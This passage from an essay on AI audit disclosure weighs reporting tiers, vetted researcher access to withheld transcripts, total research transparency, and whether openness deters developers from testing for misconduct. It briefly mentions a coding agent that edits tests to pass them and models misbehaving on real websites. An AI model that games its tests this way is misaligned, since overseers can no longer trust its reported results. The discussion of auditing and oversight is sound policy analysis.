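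The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) similarly sorts information from biological tests by whether it can go to the public, only to trusted experts, or to nobody outside the company. But its default is nearly the opposite of ISED's, which is to be as open as possible except where disclosure would be dangerous or spoil a test. The Forum, an industry group, would share information more widely only when highly confident that doing so won't create hazards, including by drawing attention to a dangerous idea. That caution is reasonable for biological weapons, but it would be a bad rule for reports about a coding agent that edits tests, because a company can almost always imagine some harm from disclosure.

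ISED's exceptions also don't include trade secrets. By its standard, OpenAI would have to defend its limit of thirty quotations in the Hugging Face report on grounds other than intellectual property. But an evaluator that followed the guidance would still be bound by any contract it had signed.

If vetted researchers could read the withheld transcripts, the public would no longer depend on one auditor's reading. This is needed because sometimes only a few people see the evidence. In METR's first exercise inside a company, only one METR employee knew what was happening, so no colleague could have told him that he was missing something. Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that the employee kept "a poker face" for three weeks in meetings with his own manager.

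The public would still have to trust the researchers, who couldn't quote the evidence when they disagreed with the auditor. They could at least publish their own count. If the developer decides who qualifies as vetted, it could favor people who have never criticised it, so it would be better for a university or a public research funder to decide.

### Opening almost everything

Total research transparency, as proposed in Plan A, would remove most of the need for a sample, a reviewer or a list of vetted readers. Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligent AI until 2040. The US and China would jointly regulate AI development. Outsiders could see nearly everything a company's researchers can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments.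 Model weights, customers' data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay secret.

Cotra favors it partly because outside scientists would no longer be limited to questions fixed in advance. Enforcement would also be easier, because researchers at rival companies have the expertise and motive to notice if a company broke the spirit of a vague rule, and they could object at once. No other part of the combined design would get so many capable people to look at a company's work.

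She also calls it "a very tall order", because it would nearly wipe out the value of the companies' intellectual property and give away much of the American lead over China. Another worry is that published techniques could make existing open-weight models more dangerous. She expects the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system built on outside auditors.

The AI Futures Project also considered a version of that system, in which auditors work inside secure sites and publish partly redacted reports. It guesses, very roughly, that about 47% of the secrets about AI methods would still leak because people remember what they have seen, compared with about 67% under total transparency. If these guesses are close, companies overestimate how much secrecy they gain by restricting auditors. But the people who made them say they aren't security experts, and a company would still care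 a great deal about a difference of 20 percentage points.

### Would developers stop looking?

The AI Futures Project concedes that openness could discourage research likely to make a company look bad, such as tests for misconduct, because the company couldn't hide the results. The same objection applies to the combined design, because a developer that expects to publish its worst transcripts may run fewer tests or delete its logs sooner.

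There is already some reason to worry that criticism will discourage companies from searching their transcripts and disclosing what they find. When Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 what its models had done on real websites, it got hostile headlines and a rebuke from the Philadelphia police. A company that had never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to disclose and would have attracted no criticism.

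Random sampling partly avoids the problem, because the auditor draws from whatever records exist without relying on the developer to search them. A rule about how long to keep logs would deal with early deletion. The auditor can also publish how much searching the developer did. A developer that reports four incidents after searching 481 million transcripts has given much better evidence of care than one that reports none after searching 5,000. The auditor could explain this in a summary, but a headline would probably leave it out.

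A developer could still choose to run fewer difficult tests. The auditor could run its own if it had enough time and access. Requiring every large developer to go through the same audit would also reduce the disadvantage of being honest, because auditors would look for problems even at companies that avoided looking themselves.
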